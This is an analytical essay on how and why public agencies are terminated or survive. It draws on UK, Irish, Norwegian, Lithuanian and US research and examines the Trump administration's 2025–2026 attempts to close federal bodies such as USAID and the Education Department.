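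Ministers kept creating agencies while closing others. By August 2011 the same government had announced eight new executive agencies, including Public Health England, according to *Executive decisions* (Jenkins and Gold, 2011).

The savings are hard to estimate. The government planned to cut the bodies' administrative costs by £2.6 billion over four years. The National Audit Office calculated in *Reorganising central government bodies* (2012) that 34 percent of this would come from closing the Regional Development Agencies and Becta, which promoted technology in schools. Another 15 percent was not really a saving, because other parts of central and local government would have to pay for the work they took over.

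By March 2015 the Cabinet Office put the total saving at £3 billion, after subtracting £506 million in costs. It reported a net saving of about £350 million in the first year, which seems to contradict Robert Behn's advice to expect higher spending in the short run. But the figures came from the departments and included cuts unrelated to the program, such as those at Natural England, which the National Audit Office notes had been shrinking since 2006. The National Audit Office's own estimate for 2012–13 was £723 million, fairly close to the Cabinet Office's £785 million, but it had the same problem. Both figures also cover only administration, and bodies that had spent £20.5 billion a year were handing that spending over to departments.

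The government also began to review its remaining bodies every three years, but it closed very few of them as a result. The first 30 reviews covered 77 bodies and recommended that 38 lose their status. Of those, 35 were probation trusts that the government was already planning to replace with private and voluntary providers. Among the other 42 bodies, the reviews led to two reclassifications and the abolition of one small advisory group on disability.

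### How threatened bodies defended themselves

Statistical studies record whether a body survived but not what happened after ministers threatened it. To find out, Dommett and Skelcher followed 12 bodies through the cull and conducted 70 interviews, including 23 with the bodies' chairs and chief executives (*Opening the Black Box of Administrative Reform*, 2014).

Most of the leaders thought it would be wrong to campaign against the government. One said that a public body should not "spend public money, fighting public money". But they felt free to point out practical problems, and many argued in private for keeping the work going even if their organisation closed. Dommett and Skelcher describe three strategies. Some bodies used their technical knowledge, which the ministry often lacked. Others relied on supporters to make their case in public. The rest accepted the decision and tried to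 improve the details.

The government had proposed to abolish ten of the 12. By March 2013 two had closed and three were on their way to closing. The government had dropped its plans to give the work of two medical regulators to another body, though it was still considering a merger. The remaining three, the Youth Justice Board, the Security Industry Authority and the Chief Coroner, had been reprieved.

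All three had strong outside support. The Security Industry Authority licenses guards and other private security workers, and the ministry had not fully realised that the security industry itself had asked for regulation. Companies that the ministry expected to welcome the abolition opposed it. The importance of outside support is even clearer in the Chief Coroner's case. The post was still vacant, so nobody in office could plan a defence, but pressure groups and members of both houses of Parliament saved it.

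Support did not always save an agency. The UK Film Council had many admirers in the film industry, and fans started a Facebook campaign that the council had not organised, but ministers had already announced that its abolition was not negotiable. Luck and timing also mattered. The council that oversaw tribunals was not spared, partly because the government had already backed down on the Youth Justice Board and the Chief Coroner and did not want to look weak.

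Dommett and Skelcher chose these cases for their variety, so a reprieve rate of three in ten is weak evidence about the other bodies. Across the whole program, most threatened bodies evidently were not reprieved. The planned reduction grew from 262 bodies to 306, and the government had completed 92 percent of it by the end of 2013.

### Ireland, Norway and Lithuania

Irish public bodies seem to last much longer than British ones. The political scientist Muiris MacCarthaigh recorded the organisations of the Irish state from its founding in 1922 to 2010, and told Kuipers and colleagues that 37 percent had ended. They divided this by the length of the study to get 0.4 percent a year. Like the rates Glor calculated, this is too low, because many of the organisations did not exist for the whole period.

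A better estimate needs an assumption about when they began. If a country creates organisations at an even pace for T years, and they end at a constant rate h, the share that has ended by the last year is:

1 − (1 − exp(−hT)) / (hT)

With T = 88 and a share of 37 percent, the Irish rate, h, is about 1.1 percent a year. The formula somewhat overestimates the rate in two countries where the true rate is known. It gives 4.2 percent a year for Lewis's American agencies, which actually ended at 3.8 percent, and 9 percent for the British public bodies, which ended at 7.4 percent. The true Irish rate is therefore probably close to 1 percent a year, which means a half-life of 60 to 70 years.

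If agencies were short-lived mainly because fewer people could veto their termination, Ireland's termination rate should be closer to Britain's, since Ireland also has a parliamentary government. Coalitions are common in Ireland and may slow terminations, but the British coalition of 2010 was not slow to end agencies. The rates may differ only because the Irish study defined termination more strictly.

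Norway's database of changes in its state administration is one of the most detailed records of its kind in any country. Vidar Rolland and Paul Roness have used it to study agencies, and they distinguish six kinds of ending: outright closure, absorption by another body, departure from the public sector, reorganisation, merger and splitting. They link the rates at which Norway created and ended agencies to seven periods of party government. Glor's figures for Norwegian ministries do not give a usable yearly rate.

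Vitalis Nakrošis and Mantas Budraitis studied Lithuanian agencies from 1990 to 2010 and found more organisational change, including closures, when a completely new coalition took power than when only some of the governing parties changed. This finding is closer to the American findings on party turnover than to Greasley and Hanretty's result.

### How much of the gap is real?

The rates with enough data to compare are:

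| Bodies | Period | Share ended | Rate per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies (Lewis) | 1946–1997 | 59% | 3.8% | 18 years |
| UK public bodies (Greasley and Hanretty) | 1985–2008 | 58% | 7.4% | 9 years |
| UK executive agencies (James and colleagues) | 1988–2010 | 60% | about 6% | about 12 years |
| Irish public organisations (MacCarthaigh) | 1922–2010 | 37% | about 1% | 60–70 years |

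On these figures, British bodies end about twice as often as American ones, but much of that gap comes from what the researchers counted. Advisory bodies make up 47 percent of the body-years in Greasley and Hanretty's data, while Lewis excluded them. In the British model, executive bodies and departments without a minister had 0.54 times the hazard of advisory ones. Combined with the overall rate, that ratio suggests that about 9 percent of advisory bodies and 5 percent of executive ones ended each year. The executive rate is the fairer comparison with Lewis's 3.8 percent. The British study also counted every change of name, which could account for most of the remaining difference.

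The rate for executive agencies is harder to explain away. They deliver services and have large staffs, yet about 6 percent of them ended each year. Nearly a fifth of those endings were changes of legal form, which Lewis might not have counted. Without them, the rate would be about 5 percent. Fewer vetoes probably shorten the lives of British agencies, but by much less than the raw rates suggest.

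Several American findings also hold in Britain. Regulators last longer than other bodies, official performance measures do little to predict closure, and the work usually continues after the organisation closes. A new minister makes a British executive agency more likely to close, much as a new party in the White House does for an American agency. But nobody has shown that a change of governing party has the same effect on Britain's more independent bodies.

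## Why do some bodies outlast the problem they were set up to solve?

Counts of closures cannot show whether governments close the right bodies, because an agency that finished its job and one that lost a political fight count the same. Kaufman listed a completed or obsolete task among the hazards agencies face, but none of the statistical studies described so far measured how much of each body's original problem remained.

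Age is the nearest substitute for a measure of whether an agency's problem has gone away. Kuipers and colleagues describe a *liability of obsolescence*, meaning that an old organisation is in danger because the world has changed around it or because it has accomplished its mission. Five of the twelve studies they reviewed tested whether old bodies are more likely to end. Four found that old bodies were safer, and the fifth found no difference. Several of these studies used the same American data, and age is a poor measure of need. The US patent system, for example, is more than 200 years old, and inventors still want patents. The results count against the idea that agencies generally wear out, but they don't show what happens to an agency whose problem has gone away.

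### Four explanations and the evidence for them

A small group of American political scientists began studying the question in the 1970s. In *A theory of termination in the policy process*, DeLeon (1977) complained that there were few closures to study because ending a program is emotionally unpleasant and politically difficult. He gave six reasons why public bodies last: people dislike thinking about endings, founders build institutions to last, organisations adapt, their allies combine to defend them, the law makes closure harder, and a closure is expensive to start. Eugene Bardach had made similar points in 1976. In 1978, Robert Behn offered a dozen hints for ending a policy, and *Terminating public programs* (Daniels, 1997) reviewed the case studies available by then.

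Most of this evidence came from single cases. Even in 2014, APPAM's *An Exploration of Policy and Program Termination*, a conference panel outline, noted that few researchers studied how policies end. But the statistical work on agencies and programs can test several of the explanations, at least indirectly.

Having many recipients in many places seems to protect a program better than having a few who care intensely. Larger programs outlast smaller ones, and in Haselswerdt's data tax breaks for companies ended more often than those for individuals. Perhaps the best-known explanation for survival is that closure hurts a few people badly and helps everyone else only slightly, but if that were the main reason, the programs with the narrowest benefits should be the safest. The Cato Institute, a think tank that campaigns for smaller government, illustrates this explanation with the federal sugar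 program. Several thousand producers gain from it, while millions of shoppers pay a little more for sugar and mostly don't know why.

Behn's advice to accept higher initial spending assumes that the cost of closure deters governments. Carpenter and Lewis found only weak evidence that deficits protect agencies, and Kuipers and colleagues report that Sun Park found no significant effect either. Closure clearly costs money in many cases, but nobody has shown convincingly that this cost changes the overall rate of termination.

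Closures also have few advocates. Bardach thought that politicians dislike admitting mistakes and get little reward for ending programs or agencies. The Cato Institute adds that legislators count spending in their own districts as a benefit, whatever it buys. A century ago, Congress was still paying for army posts left over from wars against Native Americans decades earlier, and for assay offices that the Treasury no longer wanted.

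The effect of elections fits this explanation, because politicians who opposed a program from the start have no mistake to admit. In *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, deLeon (1982) named saving money, ending inefficiency and ideology as the three motives for closure, and thought ideology mattered most. But closures would also rise after a change of party if the new majority disliked its opponents' programs, however well they worked. And Democrats closed most of the New Deal organisations that ended, so reluctance to undo their own party's work doesn't always stop politicians from closing programs.

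The fourth explanation is legal duties. Carhart (1975) argued in *The Relationship Between Termination of Policies and Contract Law* that people may have enforceable rights if they made large changes, such as starting job training, because of a program's promises. The Supreme Court limited such claims in 1990, ruling that nobody can use them to obtain money that Congress has not appropriated.

Duties in a statute are a stronger obstacle, since they bind the government until the legislature repeals them. Six of the studies that Kuipers and colleagues reviewed tested whether bodies created by law last longer. Three found that they do, and three found no effect. Even the positive results don't isolate the effect of legal duties, because closing a body created by law usually takes a vote in the legislature, whether or not the body has such duties.

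### Four agencies and their supporters

Writing after the Republican cuts of 1995, deLeon (1997) concluded in *Afterward* that agencies and programs were still hard to close, especially when unlikely allies joined forces out of self-interest. *Policy Networks and the U.S. Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four Federal Agencies* (Shockley, 2012) builds an explanation around such alliances. It compares the Civil Aeronautics Board (which regulated airlines), the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the Office of Technology Assessment and the National Endowment for the Arts. Congress tried to eliminate all four in the 1980s or 1990s, and only the arts endowment survived.

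Shockley argues that an agency can resist closure if an active network of organisations around it provides political support when it is in danger. This fits two of the cases well. The arts endowment gave grants to museums, theatres and orchestras across the country, and they had good reason to defend it. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote reports for Congress, so its main clients were the people deciding whether to close it.

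The two transport regulators are harder to explain this way, because both regulated powerful industries. According to *Sunsetting the ICC*, the airlines had asked for the Civil Aeronautics Board to regulate them. Both regulators still made much of the country's transport policy in 1966, when Congress created the U.S. Department of Transportation, according to the department's account of the period.

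Congress then took away most of their work. It deregulated the airlines in 1978 and closed the board at the start of 1985. It loosened controls on railways and trucking in 1980 and abolished the ICC fifteen years later. By then the agencies had much less to offer the industries they regulated, so the shrinking task may have weakened their network, rather than the weak network being a separate cause of closure. These two cases suggest that bodies close when their task shrinks, though it can take years. They don't show that this happens by itself, since Congress deliberately cut the tasks first.

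Only one of the four agencies survived, so any feature peculiar to the arts endowment could explain its survival equally well. For instance, it was the only one whose main job was giving out money. Researchers might also call a network lively because the agency at its centre survived. A better test would rate the networks before the votes and cover many more agencies. In Britain's 2010 cull of public bodies, outside support helped to save several bodies but not the UK Film Council.

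### The leprosy hospital at Carville

Medical advances removed the main reason for the National Leprosarium in Carville, Louisiana, decades before the government closed it. Congress had authorised a national hospital in 1917 to isolate people with leprosy, now usually called Hansen's disease, and in 1921 the federal government took over a state leprosy home to serve as that hospital. *Termination of the leprosy isolation policy in the US and Japan* (2005) reports that only 15 percent of admissions between 1930 and 1945 were voluntary.

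In 1941 Guy Faget, a doctor at the Carville hospital, began a trial of Promin, which turned out to be an effective treatment for leprosy. In 1945 the American Public Health Association advised against isolating patients. Some experts disagreed, including Faget, who still thought isolation was the only reliable way to eradicate the disease. The argument had largely ended by the late 1950s, and the last compulsory isolation reportedly took place in 1960, but the hospital stayed open for another 39 years.

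Its residents were an important reason for this, because many had lived at Carville since childhood and had nowhere else to go. In 1953 a new director told those who no longer needed hospital care to leave, and some of them sent lawyers to Washington to lobby against him. His successor promised in 1956 that the hospital would neither discharge nor keep anyone against their will.

The next serious threat came in 1981, when the Reagan administration and Congress decided to stop running public health hospitals. Patients, veterans' groups and local people lobbied for Carville, and their congressman, Gillis Long, won it an exemption. Two years later it had 98 buildings and 317 staff for 200 patients, 125 of whom also worked there part-time. Employees still received extra pay for the risk of infection, although the Public Health Service now said the risk had never been significant. A bill to end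 the extra pay failed, partly because people on the payroll objected. Congress ended it for new employees in 1985.

The Public Health Service decided in 1988 to admit no new residents, so that the hospital would eventually empty. Plans to turn the site into a prison for elderly inmates failed in 1990 and 1996. A closure law passed in 1997, after an election returned the district to a congressman who wanted to use the site for job training. The law gave the property to Louisiana, promised long-term patients free care for life and offered $33,000 a year to anyone who moved out. The hospital had 83 residents in March 1999, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Patients must leave* (1999). Paying all of them to leave would have cost about $2.7 million a year.

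This history contains most of what the termination literature describes: a small group with much to lose, employees protecting their pay, a promise of lifelong care, and a closure that required compensation. The push to close the hospital came from budget cutters, not new medical findings. Japan kept its isolation law until 1996, also partly for nonmedical reasons. Officials argued that the law was also the legal basis for patients' care, and many patients worried that they would lose their homes if it were repealed. In a 1965 survey, only 16 percent of patients intended to leave.

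Whether Carville outlived its purpose depends on what that purpose was. Frantz (2002), in *Political Resources for Policy Terminators*, treats the government's aim as one of the main questions about the case. Isolation was no longer justified by 1960 at the latest. But the government had taken people from their homes, sometimes for most of their lives, so they needed somewhere to live for the rest of their lives. Admitting new residents from 1960 to 1988 is much harder to defend, because most people with the disease no longer needed to live in a hospital.

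The treatment program never ended. HRSA's *National Hansen's Disease (Leprosy) Clinical Center, Baton Rouge, Louisiana* describes the federal clinic that continues the work. Federal money also pays for outpatient care elsewhere, according to the January 2026 revision of the Texas Department of State Health Services' *Hansen's Disease Service Delivery Work Plan* (2018). Under Berry, Burden and Howell's rule, the program would count as changed rather than terminated.

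### Did poor ratings lead to closure?

The George W. Bush administration's Program Assessment Rating Tool came closer than any of these studies to recording whether programs were still needed. Budget officials answered yes-or-no questions about each program, including whether it addressed "a specific and existing problem, interest, or need". Results counted for half of the score, purpose and design for 20 percent, management for 20 percent and planning for 10 percent. The administration eventually rated nearly 1,000 programs, or 96 percent of the total by its own count, according to the Center for Effective Government's *OMB Wraps Up First Complete Round of PART Reviews*.

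Gilmour and Lewis (2005), in *Assessing Performance Budgeting at OMB*, compared the scores with the president's budget proposals for fiscal year 2005 and found that a score ten points higher was associated with a proposed budget change 4 to 5 percentage points more favourable. But the purpose section had more influence than the results section, even though results counted for more of the score. Among 176 newly rated programs, results made no detectable difference. This may be because officials often lacked evidence of results, as 41 percent of these programs were graded "results not demonstrated".

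Program size also mattered. Among programs first rated a year earlier, ten extra rating points went with a gain of about 13 percentage points for those with budgets below $75 million, but less than one percentage point for those above $500 million. This difference was not statistically clear among programs first rated more recently. Budget officials probably find it easier to act against small programs, which have fewer defenders.

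Budget decisions for the lowest-rated programs depended on much more than their scores. Two programs scored 15 out of 100. The administration proposed ending all funding for one, which helped states pay to jail illegal immigrants, and increasing funding for the other, which compensated disabled veterans, by 16 percent. The tribal courts program scored 11 and kept the same budget. None of the first 234 programs rated had been eliminated a year later, although 11 dropped out of the data because they were no longer separate programs or had never really been separate.

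The same researchers' study of the previous year's budget, *Does Performance Budgeting Work?* (Gilmour and Lewis, 2006), found a smaller effect, and only in departments that Republicans had traditionally disliked. The effect disappeared when they adjusted for political influence on the scores. Their main analysis also left out any program whose proposed budget changed by more than 50 percent. This cutoff excluded every proposal to end a program, so the study can't show whether ratings led to closure.

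Other evidence suggests that they rarely did. Fraser and Miller (2004), in *"PART" of the Solution*, report that the president proposed to end or sharply cut twenty programs because of low scores. But in 2005 he proposed cutting or closing 154 programs, fewer than a third of which had been rated, according to the Center for Effective Government's *New PART Scores Showcase More Contradictions of Program*. Congress accepted 89 of the proposals. On the next year's list, 15 of the 45 rated programs had been graded "adequate" or better.

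Large programs could survive even the worst rating. Two of the housing department's largest programs outlasted the scheme that rated them "ineffective". The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, noted that they were among the 4 percent of programs with that rating and together cost about $9 billion a year.

Congress paid the ratings little attention. Gilmour and Lewis cite a 2003 hearing at which an experienced member of the appropriations staff admitted not knowing what the scheme was. The ratings may have been more useful for improving programs than for ending them, since GAO's *Performance Budgeting* (2004) found that one of their main effects was to draw attention to recommended changes in management and design. Kasdin and McCann's finding that the ratings did not affect which programs ended is therefore unsurprising. It also matches the British evidence that missed targets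 did not predict closure.

### When it makes sense to keep a body

A body that outlasts its original problem may still be worth the money. Government Executive's *Cutting Government Agencies Doesn't Just Happen* points out that creating and dismantling agencies with every political shift would be wasteful, because new ones take a long time to set up. In Carpenter and Lewis's learning model, the difficulty of recreating an agency is also a reason to wait before closing it.

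A simple calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose that a body costs c a year to keep, and that there is a chance p each year that the country will need it again. If the government closes it and the need returns, rebuilding will cost R, including any harm done in the meantime. The average wait is 1/p years, so keeping the body until then costs c/p on average. Ignoring interest and the cost of closure, keeping it is cheaper if:

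c < p × R

For example, suppose a body costs $5 million a year to run and would cost $80 million to rebuild. If the chance of needing it in any year is 10 percent, the expected rebuilding cost is $8 million a year, so the body is worth keeping. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected cost is only $4 million a year, and the government should close it.

A body may also find new work, which can be useful but can also be a way of avoiding closure. The ICC began as a regulator of railways, whose customers often had no alternative. That problem shrank as trucks began to undercut the railways. Congress responded by putting trucks under the commission in 1935, followed by domestic shipping in 1940 and freight forwarders in 1942. Much of the commission's new work consisted of managing the competition that had made its old task less necessary. Kuipers and colleagues give the more extreme example of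 the Australian Wheat Board, which changed from a farmers' institution into an international grain trader and got into serious trouble in the scandal over the United Nations' oil-for-food program in Iraq.

To distinguish bodies that survive for good reason from those that survive through inertia, researchers would need yearly data on each body's staff and budget and on the need it serves, such as the number of patients or regulated firms. They could then test whether the risk of closure rises as the need falls. If the need fell but the budget did not, they could check how the body spent the money and whether another agency could do the same work more cheaply.

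A researcher could start by using the Bush ratings to compare the lifespans of programs that got different answers to the question about an existing need. Gilmour and Lewis combine that answer with four others about purpose and design in their analyses. They also warn that the answer depends partly on the political views of the person giving it, so a count of patients or firms would be better evidence where one exists.

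These measures work less well for bodies that governments keep as insurance, because such bodies should look idle most of the time. To judge them, researchers would need to know how often governments have closed such a body and later had to rebuild it, and what they lost in the meantime.

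## How many US agencies have been closed since January 2025?

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he wanted to close many federal bodies, and his party controlled both chambers of Congress. Lewis found that agencies are more likely to be closed under unified government and under a president from a different party than their founder, so this period is a good test of the earlier findings.

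Of the eight best-known targets, six began under Democratic presidents. The exceptions are the Minority Business Development Agency, which Richard Nixon created by executive order in 1969, and the US Institute of Peace, which dates from Ronald Reagan's first term. Lewis measured hostility by party alone, so his data would not have captured the hostility toward either. All eight were well past the ages at which closures are most common, and the youngest, the Institute of Museum and Library Services, was 28.

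Applying Lewis's two ratios to his average rate of 3.8 percent gives a risk of about 13 percent a year, which implies one or two terminations among the eight by December 2026. One would expect more, since the president had singled these bodies out.

| Body | Legal basis | What the administration did | Courts and Congress | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Agency for International Development (USAID) | Executive order, 1961; statute, 1998 | Cancelled most programs and moved the rest to the State Department | Congress withdrew billions of dollars but left the statute alone; lawsuits continue | No longer running aid programs, but still in law |
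| Department of Education | Statute, 1979 | Halved the staff and moved programs to other departments | Supreme Court allowed the layoffs; Congress raised the budget | Open, with much of its work elsewhere |
| AmeriCorps | Statute, 1993 | Put nearly all staff on leave and cancelled grants | A judge restored both; Congress funded it | Open, under a settlement |
| National Endowment for the Humanities | Statute, 1965 | Laid off about two thirds of the staff and cancelled grants | Judges restored grants; Congress funded it | Open in early 2026 |
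| Institute of Museum and Library Services | Statute, 1996 | Put all staff on leave and cancelled grants | A judge barred its dismantling; Congress funded it | Open, under a settlement |
| Minority Business Development Agency | Executive order, 1969; statute, 2021 | Ordered it cut to the legal minimum | A judge barred its dismantling | Protected by an injunction |
| US Institute of Peace | Statute, 1984 | Removed the board and nearly all staff | Courts disagreed in 2025 | Unclear |
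| Corporation for Public Broadcasting | Statute, 1967 | Asked Congress to withdraw its money | Congress agreed | Closed |

### Closing a body by law

Congress has written all eight into law, so only Congress can abolish them, and it has abolished none. In early 2025, members introduced two bills to terminate the Department of Education, but neither had made progress by June 2026 (Oyer, 2026, *Despite new hiring, Education Department responsibilities continue to shrink*). This is because such a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats firmly oppose it, as do some Republicans (Brookings, 2026). One party can therefore hold the presidency and both chambers and still lack the votes to abolish a department.

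Congress did agree to close one much smaller body, the Office of Navajo and Hopi Indian Relocation, which helped families move after the government divided land between the two tribes. According to *DOGE's Final Failure*, in the politics newsletter Wake Up To Politics, the office had largely completed its mission and was already winding down. Its closure is a rare clear example of one of the hazards Kaufman lists, the completion of an agency's task.

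The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which helped pay for public radio and television stations, closed because Congress took away its money. A 1974 law lets a president ask Congress to cancel spending it has already approved, which is called a *rescission*. The Senate can pass a rescission with a simple majority, so the minority party cannot block it. Trump asked Congress to cancel $1.1 billion meant for the corporation and $8.3 billion in foreign aid, and Congress passed the Rescissions Act in July 2025. Congress did not need to repeal the law that created the corporation, which would have been harder.

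The clearest closure among the eight is awkward to count because the corporation was a private non-profit organisation that Congress had created and paid for, and Lewis left semi-official institutions out of his data.

### Removing the staff and grants

For most of the other targets, the administration left the law in place and tried to remove nearly everything else. Two executive orders named 11 bodies. The White House's *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025) listed four, including the Institute of Peace. A second order, published in March (Federal Register, 2025), added seven, including the library institute and the Minority Business Development Agency. Both directed the bodies to stop any work that no statute required and to reduce the rest to "the minimum presence and function required by law". The administration did not claim in either order that the president could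 abolish these bodies on his own.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) did much of the cutting. Trump had created it by reorganising and renaming the US Digital Service, and Elon Musk led its effort to cut $2 trillion from federal spending. DOGE put almost all of AmeriCorps's staff and the library institute's entire staff on leave, and pressed for deep cuts at the humanities endowment.

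The fight over the library institute is the best documented. The American Library Association and a public employees' union sued in April 2025, as did 21 states in a separate case. In May, a judge in Washington blocked a mass layoff days before it was due, but in June he declined to issue a longer-lasting order. In November a judge in Rhode Island, John McConnell, ruled for the states. School Library Journal's *A Victory for IMLS as Court Blocks Trump's Attempt to Dismantle Agency* reports that he found the dismantling illegal and unconstitutional. He permanently barred the administration from carrying out the March order at the institute, the Minority Business Development Agency and two other bodies.

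The institute reinstated its grants within two weeks. In April 2026 the administration dropped its appeal, according to the American Library Association's *Trump administration withdraws appeal, securing historic victory for libraries and IMLS* (2026). Three days later it settled the other case. In Democracy Forward's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), the government confirms that it has withdrawn all the institute's 2025 layoffs and promises no more under the order. The agreement mentions employees "who decided to return", so some may not have returned.

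The administration planned to remove nearly 90 percent of AmeriCorps' workforce and close programs worth $400 million, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, which was among those that sued. A judge ordered the administration to restore the staff and grants. A later settlement stops the administration from dismantling the agency again without warning, according to *Attorney General Mayes Secures Settlement Blocking Federal Government from Repeating AmeriCorps Cuts* from the Arizona Attorney General's Office.

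The condition of the remaining bodies is less certain. A notice above the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* mentions a court order delaying layoffs at the Minority Business Development Agency, which McConnell's injunction also covers. Neither order shows how many people still work at the agency or how much they can do.

A district judge ruled in May 2025 that the administration's takeover of the Institute of Peace was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended that ruling in June. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse connects several suits, including the institute's, with the February order.

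Judges have also protected larger agencies. In September 2026, one ruled that a plan to halve the workforce of the Federal Emergency Management Agency broke protections that Congress had set (Williams, 2026, *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half*). At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money from the Federal Reserve, a court blocked an attempt to lay off nearly all the staff. The White House then stopped asking the Federal Reserve for money. A judge ruled that this was another way of illegally closing the bureau, and in January 2026 its director requested $145 million while objecting to the ruling.

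Blocking a closure in court does not undo everything that happened before the ruling. A judge stopped the Trump administration from dismantling the National Center for Atmospheric Research, a weather and climate laboratory, but Waldman (2026) warned in *A judge said the Trump administration can't dismantle a weather research center* that the damage might already be done.

The president had an easier time closing bodies that no statute protected. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced that he had eliminated the Federal Executive Institute, a training school for senior officials that President Johnson had set up without a law. This contrast fits Lewis's finding that creation by statute roughly halves the risk of closure, though it is only one case.

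### Moving the work elsewhere

USAID was the first large target and the agency that changed most. Trump froze foreign aid on the day he took office. By March 2025 the administration had ended about 83 percent of USAID's programs, and on 1 July the State Department took over the rest (Head 2026, *Long a target of conservatives, USAID has been dismantled by Team Trump*). By then, nearly all of its 4,700 employees had lost their jobs or gone on leave. However, the law still provides for an agency of that name within the executive branch.

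Moving an agency's functions usually keeps most of its work going, as it did when the National Biological Service joined the Geological Survey. But most of USAID's work stopped before its functions moved. A larger share of its programs ended than at the Bureau of Mines, where about two thirds stopped in 1995. The Center for Global Development reported that US cuts to the World Food Programme ended food aid for 2.4 million people in Yemen alone.

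The Department of Education has shrunk more slowly. Its workforce fell from about 4,000 to about 2,000 in 2025, after the Supreme Court let the layoffs go ahead while a lawsuit over them continued. The judge in that suit has to decide whether the layoffs were ordinary ones, which the executive branch may carry out, or a disguised way of abolishing the department, which it may not do.

The Education Department has also signed *interagency agreements* for other departments to run its programs. Governments have long used such agreements, but Brookings notes that these are much larger and cover programs that Congress told the Education Department itself to oversee. Once the transfers are complete, the Labor Department will pay out more for education than for its own labour programs, according to Federal News Network's *Congress fully funded Education Dept, but it's moving ahead with reassigning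 employees* (2026).

In June 2026 the Education Department announced that Health and Human Services would run its special education programs and that the Justice Department would enforce civil rights in schools. Miranda (2026) reports in *Trump administration further guts U.S. Education Department* that this followed ten earlier agreements. The department says it will still perform all its statutory duties.

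The Education Department has started hiring again. Its student aid office, which manages $1.7 trillion in loans, lost roughly half its staff and is now adding about 380 workers, according to *The Education Department is hiring* (Turner, 2026). The loans would have to be managed even if the department closed.

These transfers also seem to have cost money, as Robert Behn would have predicted. The department spent up to $38 million on paid leave for civil rights staff whom it had tried to fire and later took back. Five anonymous employees told NPR that their work had become more complicated and possibly less efficient (WJCT News, *The Education Dept. hasn't been dismantled. It's become more inefficient, staff say*, 2026). This is a small sample, and the department maintains that its partnerships give better results. NPR could not establish the total cost.

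### What Congress paid for

For fiscal year 2026, Trump asked Congress to eliminate 46 programs and agencies, including AmeriCorps, the library institute and the humanities endowment. Congress rejected 44 of the 46 eliminations, according to Wake Up To Politics, which checked the request against the spending laws that Congress passed. The exceptions were the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which had already closed, and the relocation office, which was almost finished.

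The Washington Times (2026) separately checked 30 programs that the president had wanted to cut deeply or end. Congress eliminated one and cut two others by more than half.

| Body or program | President's request | What Congress approved for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Education | Cut of $12 billion | $79 billion, up by more than $200 million |
| AmeriCorps | Nothing | $1.25 billion |
| US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America | Nothing | $653 million |
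| Two federal college success programs | Nothing | $1.59 billion |
| Education Department's research institute | $261 million | $790 million |

Two endings out of 46 is about 4 percent in one budget year. Berry, Burden and Howell found that about 1 percent of ordinary programs end each year, so a president's request for elimination may raise the risk. But two cases are too few to measure by how much, and both could have ended without this budget. George W. Bush had much more success in 2005, when Congress accepted more than half of his proposals, although many of those were cuts rather than eliminations.

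The Republican Congress had little interest in these closures, even though a Republican president had proposed them. Ordinary spending bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they also needed some Democratic support. Similarly, in March 2018, during Trump's first term, the bureaus on his list were all still open and spending money, according to i360Gov's *Zombie agencies are nearly impossible to kill*. An analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation complained that there was "not very much progress being made".

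The administration was more willing in the second term to act without Congress or against its instructions. The 2026 spending law that funds the Education Department bars the use of its money to relocate offices or employees. The department went ahead with its transfers anyway, arguing that the law does not stop it from working with other agencies.

Congress also approved about $50 billion in foreign aid for 2026, far more than the president wanted, but an appropriation protects an agency only if the administration spends the money. *Huge grab of power* (Barry-Jester, 2026) reports that officials largely refused to follow Congress's orders on how to spend the aid. In September 2026, Trump cancelled nearly $1 billion more of approved spending, and senators from both parties called it illegal, according to *Trump rescinds nearly $1B in funds approved by Congress* (Miller, 2026).

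Congress may provide less money for fiscal year 2027. Trump proposed cutting the Education Department's spending by 2.9 percent, and the House Appropriations Committee approved a 10 percent cut. Trump has again asked Congress to end funding for the library institute.

### How many of the eight ended?

The answer ranges from none to at least seven, depending on the rule.

| What counts as an ending | Which bodies ended | Total |
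|---|---|---|
| Congress abolished the body | None | 0 |
| It continues in no other form (Berry, Burden and Howell) | Corporation for Public Broadcasting | 1 |
| It lost its name, location and function (Lewis), or dropped out of the official directory (Greasley and Hanretty) | The corporation and USAID | 2 |
| It merged or split (Boin and colleagues) | The corporation, USAID and arguably the Department of Education | 2 or 3 |
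| It lost about half its staff or more at some point, even if only to leave | All except perhaps the Minority Business Development Agency | 7 or 8 |

No researcher has used the last rule, but it probably best matches the impression a newspaper reader would have formed in the spring of 2025. Courts later reversed much of the damage at AmeriCorps and the library institute, so a study that recorded both as closed in April 2025 would have been wrong within a year.

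If the Institute of Peace never resumes its work, the counts in the second, third and fourth rows could each rise by one. The corporation might not qualify for Lewis's data, and his rule would then count only USAID as ended. USAID might not count either, because it still exists in law and the editors of the government's handbook, his source, might still list it.

DOGE itself is also hard to classify as open or closed. Trump gave its temporary arm an end date of 4 July 2026. The Deep Dive (2025) reported that Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, said of DOGE in late 2025, "That doesn't exist," and that his office had taken over many of its functions. After the official end date, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that DOGE's website was dormant but its people were still working across the government. Lewis would probably count DOGE as closed, while Berry, Burden and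 Howell would look at what its former staff are still doing.

### Easier to kill, or well protected?

USAID is the best evidence that agencies are easier to close than scholars thought. It was 63 years old, with a basis in statute and a budget of many billions of dollars. Under most theories of agency survival, it would have been considered very safe. Yet it stopped running aid programs within six months, without any vote to abolish it. A president who can dismiss an agency's staff and cancel its contracts may not need a new law to stop its work.

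Staff cuts went well beyond the eight targets. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute told Wake Up To Politics that the fall in federal employment was the largest on record in peacetime. None of the studies of closures would capture this drop, because they record whether an agency exists, not how many people work there.

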